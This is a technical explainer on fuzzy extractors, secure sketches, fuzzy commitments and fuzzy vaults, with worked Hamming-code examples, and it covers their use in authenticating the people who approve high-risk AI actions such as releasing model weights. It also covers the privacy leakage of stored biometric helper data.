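# Fuzzy extractors for authenticating the people who approve high-risk AI actions, and the privacy risks of stored biometric sketches

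## Approving high-risk AI actions, and how biometric checks work

Biometric authentication checks who a person is by measuring the body, usually a face, an iris or a fingerprint, as phones and border gates do. A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic procedure that turns such a measurement into the same secret key each time. AI companies could use fuzzy extractors to authenticate the people who approve a few unusually risky actions: releasing or copying the weights of a frontier model (the learned numbers that make up one of the most capable AI systems), starting a large training run, or letting an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) take a consequential step. Weights are the clearest case, because the company cannot recall the copies once somebody has published or stolen them.

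The usual safeguard for a high-risk AI action is a rule that a named person, the approver, must consent first. For example, under the controls described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs model weights must get a second person's authorization. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists multi-party approval. Such rules are only as reliable as the method used to distinguish the approver from another person or a piece of software acting in the approver's name.

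Passwords, codes and badges are weak evidence of who approved an action, because anyone who has them can use them. The six-digit codes that a phone app generates expire, but a fake login page can pass a code on to the real one while it is still valid. For this reason, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, does not count them as resistant to phishing. People also hand over their credentials willingly, and increasingly to software. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a working group on AI and identity reported that its members had seen private equity firms run AI assistants on partners' own logins, and insurers use AI agents that decided claims while signed in as human adjusters. The logs then record the software's actions as the human's. These are members' reports and not a survey, so they show that the practice exists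 but give little indication of how common it is.

Stolen logins are also only one way into a system. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the telecom company's yearly study of data breaches, attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13 per cent of cases and by exploiting software flaws in 31 per cent. An intruder who exploits a software flaw may bypass the approval step, in which case no check on the approver's identity, biometric or otherwise, will stop them.

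A physical security key, a small device that signs login requests with a secret stored in its chip, protects fairly well against phishing. Under the common WebAuthn standard, the key ties its signed response to the genuine site's name, so a fake site can't reuse it. But the response proves only that someone has the key, and a biometric check adds evidence of who that person is.

### Readings, templates and thresholds

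A biometric check begins with a camera or sensor, and software turns each capture into a reading, a string of bits or numbers that describes the features it found. Iris software commonly produces a string of bits called an iris code. Face software runs the photograph through a neural network to get a list of numbers. The models used in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) produce 512 numbers. At enrolment, the system stores one reading as the template and compares every later reading with it.

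Later readings never match the template exactly. The light changes, an eyelid covers part of the iris, a finger presses harder or lands at an angle, and the sensor adds noise. The system therefore has to accept readings that are close enough to the template instead of requiring an exact match.

The usual measure of closeness between bit strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose an approver's template is 1011001110 and a reading on a later day is 1010001111. They differ in the fourth and tenth positions, so the distance is 2. A stranger's reading of 0111010100 is at distance 5 from the template. If the threshold, the largest distance the system accepts, is 3, the system accepts the approver and rejects the stranger.

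Two rates describe how well a threshold works over many attempts. The true accept rate is the share of genuine attempts that succeed, and the false match rate is the share of attempts by other people that succeed. Loosening the threshold raises both rates. If a stranger's ten bits were coin tosses, 176 of the 1,024 possible strings would fall within distance 3 of the template, a false match rate of about 17 per cent. Tightening the threshold to 1 cuts that to about 1 per cent, but also rejects the approver, whose second reading was 2 bits off. Longer strings make it easier to accept the approver while rejecting strangers. With 100 independent bits and the same proportional tolerance, 30 errors, a random stranger would pass about once in 25,000 tries. Real readings distinguish people less well than their length suggests, because neighbouring bits tend to be correlated.

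NIST requires a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, and recommends that fewer than 5 per cent of genuine attempts fail. An approver who is occasionally rejected can try again. The system must disable the biometric check after at most 100 consecutive failures, or 50 if it has no safeguard against fakes. At the maximum false match rate, 100 different strangers trying once each would have roughly a 1 per cent chance that any of them would be accepted.

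That arithmetic covers only strangers who present their own faces or fingers, not someone who tries to imitate the approver. This is one reason NIST does not allow a biometric to be used alone. The other, more important here, is that biometric traits are not secret. Anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris pattern. Systems try to compensate by checking for a photograph, mask or mould in front of the sensor. NIST requires these checks for faces and recommends them for irises and fingerprints. They help only to the extent that the sensor and its software can be trusted.

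### Why a hash cannot protect a reading

Stored templates are sensitive, and websites long ago solved what looks like the same problem for passwords by storing a hash of each password instead. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The same input always gives the same output, but even the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated one. For example, the widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. When a user logs in, the site hashes the password they typed and checks that it exactly matches the stored hash, so a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords directly.

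The method fails for biometric readings because even similar readings have unrelated hashes. The approver's two strings above differ in only two bits, but no threshold on the distance between their hashes would show that they match. With ten-bit strings, the system could hash all 56 strings within distance 2 of the new reading and check each hash against the stored one. A 1,000-bit reading with up to 100 errors has more than 10^139 candidates, which is too many to hash.

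A matching system therefore has to store biometric data in a form that keeps similar readings similar. Itkis, Chandar and colleagues (2015) point out in *Iris Biometric Security Challenges and Possible Solutions* that this requirement makes a truly one-way template hard to design. Encrypting the template protects it on disk, but an ordinary server must decrypt it to compare it with a new reading.

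Another approach is to remove the noise before hashing. The standard tool for this is an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The simplest one repeats every bit three times. The sender turns 1 into 111, and a receiver who gets 101 takes a majority vote and recovers the 1. More generally, if any two valid strings of a code differ in at least 2t + 1 places, a decoder can correct up to t errors, because the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other valid string. The repetition code's two valid strings, 000 and 111, differ in 3 places, so it corrects one error. Biometric readings are not valid strings of a code, so using a code on them requires storing extra information that connects the two, and the main difficulty is how much that information gives away.

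If the repair recovers exactly the same string each time, the system can use that string to make a cryptographic key, a secret string of bits that controls an operation such as encrypting a file or signing a message. The key has to be exact, because a file encrypted under one key will not open under another that differs by a single bit. It also has to be hard to guess. Itkis and colleagues aim for 128 bits, the length used by a standard cipher, which gives about 3.4 × 10^38 equally likely keys.

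A long value can still be easy to guess. Min-entropy measures, in bits, how hard a value is to guess in one try. If the best single guess succeeds with probability 2^−m, the value has m bits of min-entropy. A four-digit PIN picked at random has about 13.3 bits, since the best guess succeeds once in 10,000. If one person in ten chose 1234, the min-entropy would drop to about 3.3 bits, even though all 10,000 PINs remained possible. Dodis, Reyzin and Smith (2007) chose this worst-case measure in *Fuzzy Extractors* because an attacker will try the most likely value first. They also wanted to assume as little as possible about how readings are distributed, because a determined attacker may have collected more data on this than the designers did.

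### Three ways to use a reading

An approval system can combine these parts in three ways, which differ in whether they involve a comparison and, if so, where it happens.

In server matching, the company or its supplier keeps the approvers' templates on a central machine. The approver looks into a camera, which sends the reading to the server. The server measures the distance between the reading and the approver's template, and allows the action if the distance is under a threshold. This is simple and works from any suitable camera. Itkis and colleagues object that the whole check depends on a single bit, match or no match, which an attacker or a hardware fault can flip. The templates must also be accessible whenever somebody authenticates, which exposes them to theft. And because a yes or no contains no key, the server must already hold the keys to everything the approver might unlock. NIST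 recommends doing the comparison on the person's own device instead, because a central store is more open to large-scale attacks.

In device matching, the template stays inside a phone, laptop or security key. The approval system sends the device a fresh random number. The approver touches the sensor, and the device compares the reading with its template. If they match, the device unlocks a private key held in protected hardware and signs the number. The system checks the signature with the matching public key, which is safe to store because nobody can sign with it. The reading never leaves the device, and NIST requires the device to erase it after use. Many passkeys, the credentials now replacing passwords on websites, work this way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents their own credentials, applies the method to approvals. A human uses an ordinary passkey to sign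 a statement of what an agent may do.

Here the approval system receives only the device's report that a check succeeded. The hardware key is random and unrelated to the approver's body. Many devices also accept a PIN when the sensor fails, and NIST requires that people always have a non-biometric alternative, so a colleague who has the device and knows the PIN may also be able to approve actions.

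The derived-key arrangement removes the comparison. At enrolment, a fuzzy extractor computes a key from the biometric reading, keeps a helper string that should be useless to anyone without a similar reading, and discards both the reading and the key. When the approver returns, the new reading and the helper string produce the same key, which the approver can use to decrypt a file or sign a consent. A stranger's reading gives no usable key. An attacker therefore has no match decision to change and, between uses, no key on the machine to steal.

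A fuzzy extractor must return the key for any sufficiently close reading, whatever its source. An attacker who has the helper string and a good enough image of the approver's iris might therefore compute the key, bypassing the sensor and its checks for fakes. The security of the scheme also depends on the reading being hard to guess, which is difficult to reconcile with NIST's position that biometric characteristics are not secrets. NIST's guidelines allow a biometric only alongside a physical device, so a key derived from the body alone would not qualify.

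### What AI developers are known to use

No known public report describes an AI developer that derives approvers' cryptographic keys from their biometrics. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more conventional methods. At Anthropic, the employee requesting model weights authenticates with a physical security key. OpenAI protects its own staff and infrastructure with YubiKeys, a brand of such keys, according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Since June 2026, the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) have also required individual members of its programme for trusted cybersecurity users to sign in with passkeys or security keys to use its most cyber-capable models.

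OpenAI and Anthropic both use biometrics, but for other purposes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for entry to sensitive labs, news that McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* traces to the Financial Times. These scans control who enters a room but don't establish who approved what once inside. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* explains that some users must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie, both of which the outside firm Persona collects and holds. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* says the selfie is used for biometric matching and to detect that a live person took it. This is close to server matching, but it screens customers, not the staff who approve access to weights.

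The nearest published proposal to a derived key for approvals is BIND, a scheme by Benjamin and colleagues at Michigan State in which a person authorises an AI agent with a fresh face reading. Software encodes the agent's identifier and permitted task with an error-correcting code, then masks the result with the reading, which serves as the key. The agent carries this masked token. When the agent tries to act, an identity provider unmasks the token with the person's enrolled template. If the template is close enough to the original reading, the error correction recovers the identifier and task exactly. But the provider stores the template unencrypted, so a thief who copied its database would get much the same data as from server matching. Benjamin and colleagues suggest other ways to protect the template and leave a rigorous security analysis to future work.

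Their headline result is a true accept rate of 96 per cent with no false matches on one set of frontal face photographs. With the same face model and settings, the true accept rate was about 93 per cent on a second set and 89 per cent on a third. On the second set, 0.12 per cent of impostor attempts succeeded, twelve times NIST's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The absence of false matches on the first set is also weak evidence that the system meets that ceiling. Every nonzero false match rate the team reports for those photographs is a multiple of 0.2 per cent, which suggests a test of about 500 impostor comparisons, far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000.

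## Secure sketches and fuzzy extractors defined

A system that derives a key from biometric readings has to correct the errors in later readings and, because some readings are more common than others, even out the randomness. Dodis and colleagues defined a tool for each job in a 2004 paper, which they expanded in 2008. A secure sketch is stored data that lets the system recover the enrolled reading exactly from a close one. A fuzzy extractor produces a key that is almost uniformly random, meaning every possible key is almost equally likely. The standard fuzzy extractor design starts from a secure sketch, but a later one, sample-then-lock, instead locks the key under many small random samples of the reading's bits.

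### What a secure sketch must do

A secure sketch has two procedures. At enrolment, the sketching procedure SS takes the reading w and outputs a sketch s, which the system stores in place of the reading. When the person returns with a new reading w′, the recovery procedure Rec takes w′ and s, and must output exactly w if the distance between w and w′ is at most t, a fixed number called the tolerance. If the distance is greater than t, the definition doesn't restrict the output, so Rec may return a wrong reading without warning.

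The definition works with any measure of distance. Hamming distance suits iris codes. Dodis and colleagues also built sketches for sets of features, such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or meet, and for typed text, where the distance counts insertions and deletions. Face software usually compares its lists of numbers by straight-line distance. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena knew of only two earlier fuzzy extractors with practical settings for that distance (*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, 2025). BIND, the scheme for authorising AI agents, avoids needing one by converting the numbers to bits first.

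A secure sketch must protect the reading from an attacker who has the sketch s but no similar reading. If the reading has at least m bits of min-entropy beforehand, it must still have at least m̃ bits after the attacker sees s. This must hold for every distribution of readings with at least m bits of min-entropy, so the designer does not need to know which readings are common. However, the guarantee depends on a trustworthy lower limit on the min-entropy, which no construction can supply.

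Some sketches give away more than others, so m̃ is an average, and the way of averaging matters. For each possible sketch, Dodis and colleagues take the attacker's best chance of guessing the reading. They average those chances and only then convert the result to bits:

m̃ = −log₂ E_s [ max_w Pr(W = w | s) ]

Here W is the unknown reading and E_s is the average over sketches. They justify averaging before taking the logarithm with the example of a 1,000-bit secret. Suppose half of the possible sketches reveal all of it and the other half reveal nothing. Averaging the bits would give 500, which seems secure, yet an attacker would guess the secret half the time. Their formula gives just under 1 bit.

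One person can be badly protected even when the average m̃ is high, which matters when a company has only a handful of approvers. In general, a record leaves at least m̃ − log₂(1/δ) bits with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that a given approver's record falls more than 10 bits below m̃ is therefore under 1 in 1,000.

### The code-offset construction

The code-offset construction stores the difference between a reading and a randomly chosen codeword, which is one of the valid strings of an error-correcting code.

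The [7,4] Hamming code, which turns 4 message bits into a 7-bit codeword, is small enough to show every step. Any two of its 16 codewords differ in at least 3 places, so the code corrects one error (t = 1). XOR, written ⊕, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

| Stage | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Take the approver's reading, w | 1011001 |
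| | Pick a random codeword, c | 1110000 |
| | Store the sketch, s = w ⊕ c | 0101001 |
| Later use | Take a new reading, w′ | 1011011 |
| | Combine it with the sketch, w′ ⊕ s | 1110010 |
| | Decode to the nearest codeword | 1110000 |
| | Combine that with the sketch, c ⊕ s | 1011001 |

The new reading w′ differs from the enrolled reading w only in the sixth bit. XORing w′ with the sketch s therefore gives the codeword c with its sixth bit flipped, because w′ ⊕ s = c ⊕ (w ⊕ w′). The decoder corrects that bit, and XORing the corrected codeword with the sketch recovers the enrolled reading.

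If the new reading were wrong in two places, say 1011010, the same steps would give the codeword 0110011 and the reading 0011010, which is wrong in three places. The calculation would not reveal the mistake. As Wang, Rane and colleagues note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Authentication, Privacy and Reusability Across Secure Biometric Systems* (2011), many practical systems therefore also store a hash of the codeword and check the decoder's output against it.

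The sketch 0101001 is consistent with 16 readings, one for each codeword. If all 128 readings were equally likely beforehand, the sketch reduces the min-entropy from 7 bits to 4. In general, with a code that turns k bits into n, a reading that had m bits of min-entropy beforehand has at least m − (n − k) bits left.

Correcting more errors makes a sketch less secure. It requires codewords that are further apart, which leaves room for fewer of them, so k falls and the sketch loses more entropy. For uniformly random readings, Dodis and colleagues showed that no sketch guaranteed to correct the same number of errors can lose less entropy than one built from the best available code. A designer who accepts that recovery will occasionally fail can correct considerably more errors.

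### The syndrome construction

The Hamming code is linear, which means the XOR of any two codewords is another codeword. Every codeword of a linear code passes a fixed set of parity checks. The [7,4] code has three checks, which require an even number of 1s among bits 1, 3, 5 and 7, among bits 2, 3, 6 and 7, and among bits 4, 5, 6 and 7. The syndrome of a string lists the results, with a 1 for each check that fails. The syndrome construction stores only the syndrome of the reading.

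The enrolled reading 1011001 fails only the check on bits 1, 3, 5 and 7, so its sketch is 100. The later reading 1011011 fails all three checks, so its syndrome is 111. The two syndromes differ in the checks on bits 2, 3, 6 and 7 and on bits 4, 5, 6 and 7. Bit 6 is the only bit in both of these checks but not in the first, so it must be the bit that changed. Flipping it in the later reading recovers the enrolled one.

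The syndrome is a shorter form of the code-offset sketch. The string 0101001 also has the syndrome 100, because the codeword inside it passes every check and so doesn't change the syndrome. Anyone with the syndrome can make a code-offset sketch by picking a random string that has that syndrome. Wang and colleagues compared the two forms for readings whose bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both forms wrongly accept and reject people at the same rates and leak the same amount of information, so the random codeword adds no privacy. They differ only in storage, with the code-offset sketch taking n bits and the syndrome n − k (7 and 3 in the example).

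### Turning the recovered reading into a key

The recovered reading would make a poor key because the attacker may know which readings are common and can use the sketch to rule some out. A randomness extractor is a function that uses a random seed, which can be public, to turn such an unevenly distributed value into a shorter, nearly uniform one.

A simple extractor computes each bit of the key as the parity of a random subset of the reading's bits, and the seed lists the subsets. If a subset contains positions 1, 3, 4 and 6, the reading 1011001 has three 1s in those positions. Three is odd, so that key bit is 1. If the key has ℓ bits, two different readings give the same key with probability 2^−ℓ over the choice of seed. Functions with this property are called universal hash functions. Unlike SHA-256, they don't rely on an unproven assumption about how hard they are to break.

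A fuzzy extractor combines the sketch and the extractor into two procedures. At enrolment, the generation procedure Gen makes a sketch of w, picks a seed and applies the extractor to w. It outputs the ℓ-bit key R and the helper string P, which contains the sketch and the seed. The system stores only P. Later, the reproduction procedure Rep takes w′ and P, uses the sketch to recover w, and applies the extractor with the same seed. If w′ is within distance t of w, Rep must return exactly R.

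R must look almost uniform even to someone who has P, provided the reading has at least m bits of min-entropy. The definition measures "almost" by statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's actual and ideal probabilities. A one-bit key that is 1 with probability 0.6 is at distance 0.1 from a fair coin. For a fuzzy extractor, the distance between the pair (R, P) and a uniform key paired with the same P must be at most ε. Using R instead of a uniform key therefore raises any attack's chance of success by at most ε.

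This also limits false matches, because a stranger who runs Rep on their own reading is in effect guessing the key, and a guess succeeds with probability at most 2^−ℓ + ε. Conversely, if strangers' readings fall within the tolerance once in 10,000 tries, the highest false match rate NIST's guidelines allow, then ε cannot be much smaller than 1 in 10,000 for a key of any useful length. A system can therefore meet the usual standard for biometric matching and still be far too weak as a source of keys.

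### How long the key can be

For universal hash functions, a standard result known as the leftover hash lemma bounds the distance from uniform by ½ · √(2^(ℓ − m̃)). Setting this equal to ε and solving for ℓ gives the longest key that the lemma guarantees:

ℓ = m̃ − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

With 128 bits of min-entropy remaining and ε = 2^−32, about one in 4.3 billion, the key has 128 − 64 + 2 = 66 bits. Extracting a nearly uniform key uses up so much entropy that, with the toy example's 4 remaining bits, the lemma puts even a one-bit key only within about 0.18 of uniform.

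An ε of 2^−32 is also fairly loose by cryptographic standards. Dodis and colleagues suggest 2^−80 in the 2008 paper and, as an example, 2^−100 in their earlier survey. Either value would use up all 128 bits.

| ε | Key length from 128 remaining bits | Remaining bits needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−32 | 66 | 190 |
| 2^−80 | none | 286 |
| 2^−100 | none | 326 |

A pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string into a longer one, could stretch the 66 bits to any length. An attacker would still have only 2^66 possible starting strings to try, far fewer than the 2^128 that Itkis and colleagues aim for with irises.

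Another way to avoid the bound is to replace the universal hash with a cryptographic hash and analyse it as if it were a perfectly random function. As Dodis and colleagues explain, the key can then be as long as the designer likes. It stays within ε of uniform for any attacker who computes the hash at most 2^(m̃ − log₂(1/ε)) times, or 2^96 with 128 remaining bits and ε = 2^−32. This is much less restrictive, but it relies on a heuristic assumption that no real hash function satisfies in general. The key is also no harder to find than the reading, since an attacker can guess readings instead of keys.

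The basic guarantee assumes a single enrolment, an unaltered helper string P, and an attacker who has P but not R. If a system stored R to check the key later, a thief would get both P and R, and the reading's min-entropy could fall by up to another ℓ bits, from 128 to 62 in the example. Dodis and colleagues suggest storing only a one-way function of R. An approval system could instead use R to generate a signing key pair and keep only the public key.

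Recent work uses the same two procedures but often adds requirements. Prabhakar and colleagues require that an attacker who has both the output and the helper string still cannot feasibly find a reading close to the original. *Efficient cross-domain multi-factor authentication* (2026) also requires that nobody can feasibly derive a suitable template from the two outputs.

### Fuzzy commitment

The code-offset construction is older than the secure sketch. *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (Juels and Wattenberg, 1999) used it to protect a key chosen independently of the biometric reading. The system picks a random codeword as the key, then stores the codeword's hash and the difference between the reading and the codeword. In the Hamming example, the key would be 1110000, and the system would store its hash and the offset 0101001. A later reading that is close enough to the first lets the system recover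 the codeword and check it against the hash. The scheme stops at the codeword, whereas a secure sketch goes on to recover the original reading, from which a fuzzy extractor computes its key.

The difference matters less in practice than it first appears, because a fuzzy extractor can also work with a signing key that an approver already has and the company wants to keep. The system encrypts that key under R and stores the result.

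Juels and Wattenberg's security proof assumes that every reading is equally likely. If some readings are more common than others, some codewords are also more likely than others given the stored offset. They acknowledge that the designer would then need to know the distribution of readings in detail. Fuzzy extractors don't assume that readings are equally likely, but their keys are shorter as a result.

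For a fingerprint reading of about 540 bits, Juels and Wattenberg propose a code with n = 511 and k = 76 that corrects 85 errors, almost 17 per cent of the bits. If readings are uniform, this gives a perfectly uniform key of 76 bits. Under the general bound with ε = 2^−32, the same code gives only 14 bits even when the reading has all 511 bits of min-entropy, and no key when the reading has fewer than 498 bits of min-entropy.

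Juels and Wattenberg also prove that, as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, nobody can construct a record that opens to two substantially different readings. The definition of a secure sketch doesn't include this property. They point out that it prevents a person from enrolling in a way that would later let them blame somebody else. This protection would be useful in a dispute over who approved an action. BIND is also a fuzzy commitment, with the agent's encrypted identifier and task in place of the key. Benjamin and colleagues include a hash in the agent's token so that the identity provider can check what it recovers.

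### The fuzzy vault

Bit-by-bit comparison works poorly for fingerprints. Software describes a finger as a set of ridge points, and each scan may miss some, add others or list them in a different order. One missing point near the start of the list would shift every point after it out of position. *A Fuzzy Vault Scheme* (Juels and Sudan, 2002) describes a method in which order does not matter.

The system turns the secret into the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at each feature of the reading. Suppose the secret is the pair (3, 2), which gives the line y = 3 + 2x, and the features are 1, 4, 6 and 7. The genuine points are (1, 5), (4, 11), (6, 15) and (7, 17). The system mixes them with decoys that lie off the line, such as (2, 14), (3, 4), (5, 9) and (8, 12), and stores all the points. A later reading with the features 1, 4, 6 and 8 selects three genuine points and one decoy.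 Error correction finds the line through the three genuine points and recovers the secret. Real vaults use longer polynomials, arithmetic over a finite field and many more decoys, so that many false polynomials fit the stored points as well as the true one does.

Juels and Sudan calculate the security of a phone number locked under a person's 22 favourite films, chosen from about 10,000. Anyone whose own list includes at least 18 of the 22 can unlock the phone number, and the proof gives roughly 43 bits of security. Requiring 20 shared films raises that to about 70 bits.

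Dodis and colleagues later showed that the vault is a secure sketch for sets, but that it loses a lot of min-entropy unless it stores a very large number of points. Their improved version needs no decoys and cuts both the loss and the storage to nearly the minimum. According to *Closing the Performance Gap in Biometric Cryptosystems* (2025), later analyses found that the original vault is also vulnerable to linkage attacks, which compare records from the same person to connect the vaults and expose the reading.

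### Why encrypting the template is different

An encrypted template is also unreadable without a secret, but that secret is an ordinary key that the system has to store, whereas a fuzzy extractor has no such stored key. Lecture slides by Nandakumar, one of BIND's designers, list the safety of the encryption key as a problem with the method. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that encryption gives no protection if a thief takes everything the system stores, including the key.

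A helper string protects an easily guessed biometric reading poorly, whereas encryption protects it well if a thief gets only the encrypted template, because the thief would still have to break a random key.

Wang and colleagues analyse a combination of the two, in which the system masks the sketch with a random key and stores that key on the approver's smart card. In their model, neither the masked sketch nor the card alone reveals anything about the reading. The approver has to carry the card, and a thief who gets both the card and the stored record learns as much as they would from an unmasked sketch.

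## What it means for a sketch to reveal nothing

A thief who steals an unmasked sketch always learns something about the reading, although descriptions of these systems can suggest otherwise. Dodis and colleagues label the helper string "safely public", and Prabhakar and colleagues write that releasing it reveals no information about the derived key. Both descriptions are correct, but neither means that the helper string reveals nothing about the person. A designer who says that a sketch reveals nothing could mean any of four things:

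- Key secrecy: the derived key looks random to someone who has the helper string.
- Unguessability: the reading stays hard to guess for someone who has the helper string.
- Property hiding: no fact about the reading becomes easier to predict.
- Independence: the stored data has no statistical connection with the reading at all.

Fuzzy extractors keep the key secret by definition, and secure sketches keep the reading hard to guess. But a helper string can expose much of the reading without endangering the key. Suppose a 1,000-bit reading has 800 bits of min-entropy and the helper string includes 100 of the reading's bits in the clear. At least 700 bits of min-entropy remain, before counting what the sketch gives away, and that may be plenty for a key. *Upgrading Fuzzy Extractors* (Cachet, Hamlin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helper string that leaks one random bit of the template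 and still meets the definition. Conversely, a system that stored a randomly chosen key in the clear would reveal nothing about the reading, but the key would be worthless.

Recent proposals mostly aim to make biometric readings unguessable. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) defines a cloud system as secure if each person's reading stays computationally unpredictable to someone who has the whole database. Benjamin and colleagues rely on the entropy of the face features and the properties of the error-correcting code to protect BIND's masked token.

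### Why the stored data cannot be independent of the reading

In the Hamming-code example, the sketch cuts 128 possible readings to 16. A cleverer sketch could not avoid this.

Suppose two different readings, w₀ and w₁, could both have produced the same sketch s, and they differ in at most 2t places. Then some string w′ lies within distance t of both. Given w′ and s, the recovery procedure would have to return both w₀ and w₁, which is impossible. The readings consistent with a given sketch must therefore be more than 2t apart, so they form an error-correcting code. A sketch independent of the reading would have to be consistent with every possible reading, including neighbours that differ in a single bit, so a sketch that corrects errors can't be independent of the reading.

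Dodis and colleagues turn this argument into a general bound. Let K(t) be the number of codewords in the largest code that corrects t errors. If every reading is equally likely, the min-entropy left after the sketch satisfies

m̃ ≤ log₂ K(t)

To correct one error in a 7-bit string, no two codewords can share a neighbour or be neighbours themselves. Each codeword therefore takes up eight strings, itself and its seven neighbours, so at most 128 / 8 = 16 codewords fit. This means a sketch can keep at most 4 of the 7 bits secret, which the Hamming code achieves. When some readings are more likely than others, the bound depends on the largest code that fits inside the set of plausible readings, which is very hard to calculate. Dodis and colleagues conjecture that their constructions are the best possible in this case too, but have no proof.

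The unavoidable loss is large at realistic sizes. Juels and Wattenberg's proposed fingerprint code corrects 85 errors in 511 bits and reveals up to 435 bits. By the same counting argument, any sketch guaranteed to correct that many errors must reveal at least 327 bits of a uniformly random reading.

A fuzzy extractor is also subject to the bound, even though it doesn't have to recover the reading. Dodis and Smith (2005) proved this in *Correcting Errors Without Leaking Partial Information*, at least for cases where the number of tolerated errors, t, reaches the order of √n, which is about 32 for a 1,000-bit reading. Readings that give different keys with the same helper string must also be more than 2t apart, so the helper string rules out the strings in between. According to Dodis and colleagues, the information the helper string must reveal grows roughly in proportion to t.

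These results use mutual information, the average number of bits an observer learns about the reading from the stored data. It is 3 bits in the Hamming example. Wang and colleagues use the same measure for privacy leakage. The leakage can be zero if the system tolerates no errors, because the helper string is then just the extractor's random seed, or if the system has a separate secret, such as a random key on a smart card that masks the sketch. A biometric system that stores only a helper string must tolerate errors and has no separate secret, so neither case applies to it.

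### Hiding every property instead

Since some leakage is unavoidable, Dodis and Smith asked whether a sketch could at least avoid leaking anything useful. They used a definition called entropic security, which formalises property hiding. Let Y(W) be the stored data for an unknown reading W. For every attacker A who sees Y(W), there must be an attacker A\* who sees nothing and does almost as well at predicting any property f of the reading:

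| Pr[A(Y(W)) = f(W)] − Pr[A\*() = f(W)] | ≤ ε

The property f can be anything computable from the reading, such as a yes-or-no fact, a group of bits or the entire reading. The guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker has, but only for readings whose min-entropy is above a stated threshold. It is stronger than unguessability. It covers the entire reading, so the reading must be hard to guess, but it also rules out sketches that leave the reading hard to guess while disclosing some particular fact with certainty.

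The syndrome construction does this. Anyone who has the sketch 100 in the Hamming example can tell that the reading has an odd number of 1s among bits 1, 3, 5 and 7. With the same code, every enrolled person's sketch discloses the parities of the same sets of bits. No sketch computed without randomness can be entropically secure, because the sketch itself is a property of the reading.

Dodis and Smith solve this by choosing the code at random from a suitable family for each enrolment and storing the choice with the syndrome. For example, rearranging the seven positions of the Hamming code gives 30 different codes, each of which discloses the parities of 7 of the 35 possible groups of four bits. The parity of bits 1, 3, 5 and 7, which is always public with a fixed code, becomes public one time in five when the code is chosen at random from these 30. For a random linear code with k message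 bits, the chance that the sketch discloses any particular parity is about 2^−k, or less than one in 10^22 for k = 76. Nobody knows how to decode random linear codes efficiently, so Dodis and Smith start from a structured code with a fast decoder and randomise it so that the decoder still works.

The proof that this hides all properties, not just parities, treats the sketch as a randomness extractor. With a suitable family of codes, the sketch looks almost uniformly random for any group of people whose readings are unpredictable enough. Suppose half of all people have some trait. If the readings are unpredictable enough both among people with the trait and among people without it, the two groups' sketches follow almost the same distribution, so a sketch barely helps predict the trait.

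This does not contradict the lower bound. A random code's syndrome is as long as a fixed code's and reveals as many bits about the reading. With a random code, however, chance determines which facts leak, after somebody has decided which facts matter. *On Extractors, Error-Correction and Hiding All Partial Information* points out that an attacker may well learn many facts from a particular sketch, but is unlikely to learn any given fact specified in advance. It also warns that two stored records can each be entropically secure and yet together reveal the whole reading, so the guarantee covers only one enrolment.

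This guarantee requires high min-entropy. For binary readings, Dodis and Smith require at least a constant fraction of the reading's length. Their scheme then corrects a constant fraction of errors, and ε shrinks exponentially as readings get longer. They don't give the constants for particular lengths, and Dodis and colleagues say that the binary version loses significantly more min-entropy than the best ordinary sketches. For sketches that are also extractors, Dodis and Smith prove that the remaining min-entropy must be at least about 2 log₂(1/ε). Keeping ε to 2^−32 therefore requires about 64 remaining bits. If a sketch revealed 435 bits, as the fingerprint code can, the reading would need about 500 bits of min-entropy out of 511.

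The private sketch loses less entropy when readings are made of large symbols, where each position can take more values than there are positions. It then loses no more than the best ordinary sketch, though it takes up more storage.

### Private fuzzy extractors

A private fuzzy extractor extends property hiding from the sketch to everything the extractor outputs. In Dodis and Smith's definition, the helper string and the key together must be entropically secure. The definition includes the key, which is supposed to stay secret, because an application may expose it, for example by using it as a one-time pad (a key XORed directly onto a message) for a message that the attacker already knows. The reading should stay private even then. An entropically secure sketch followed by an ordinary extractor meets this definition.

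The computational version of the definition covers only attackers with realistic computing power. Cachet and colleagues call a fuzzy extractor weakly private if, for every such attacker who sees the helper string and the key, a simulator given only their lengths can predict any yes-or-no property of the reading almost as well. The privacy is "weak" because the definition covers only yes-or-no properties, whereas Dodis and Smith allow any function.

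*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) shows how to make any secure sketch private in this computational sense. The method uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. The program contains the ordinary sketch, uses it to run the recovery procedure on a new reading, and compares the result with a stored target. If they match, the program releases a secret; otherwise, it outputs nothing. The system stores only the obfuscated program. The security proof assumes that it is infeasible to solve large systems of linear equations with small random errors, a well-studied problem. It also requires the target to stay unpredictable to someone who has the sketch.

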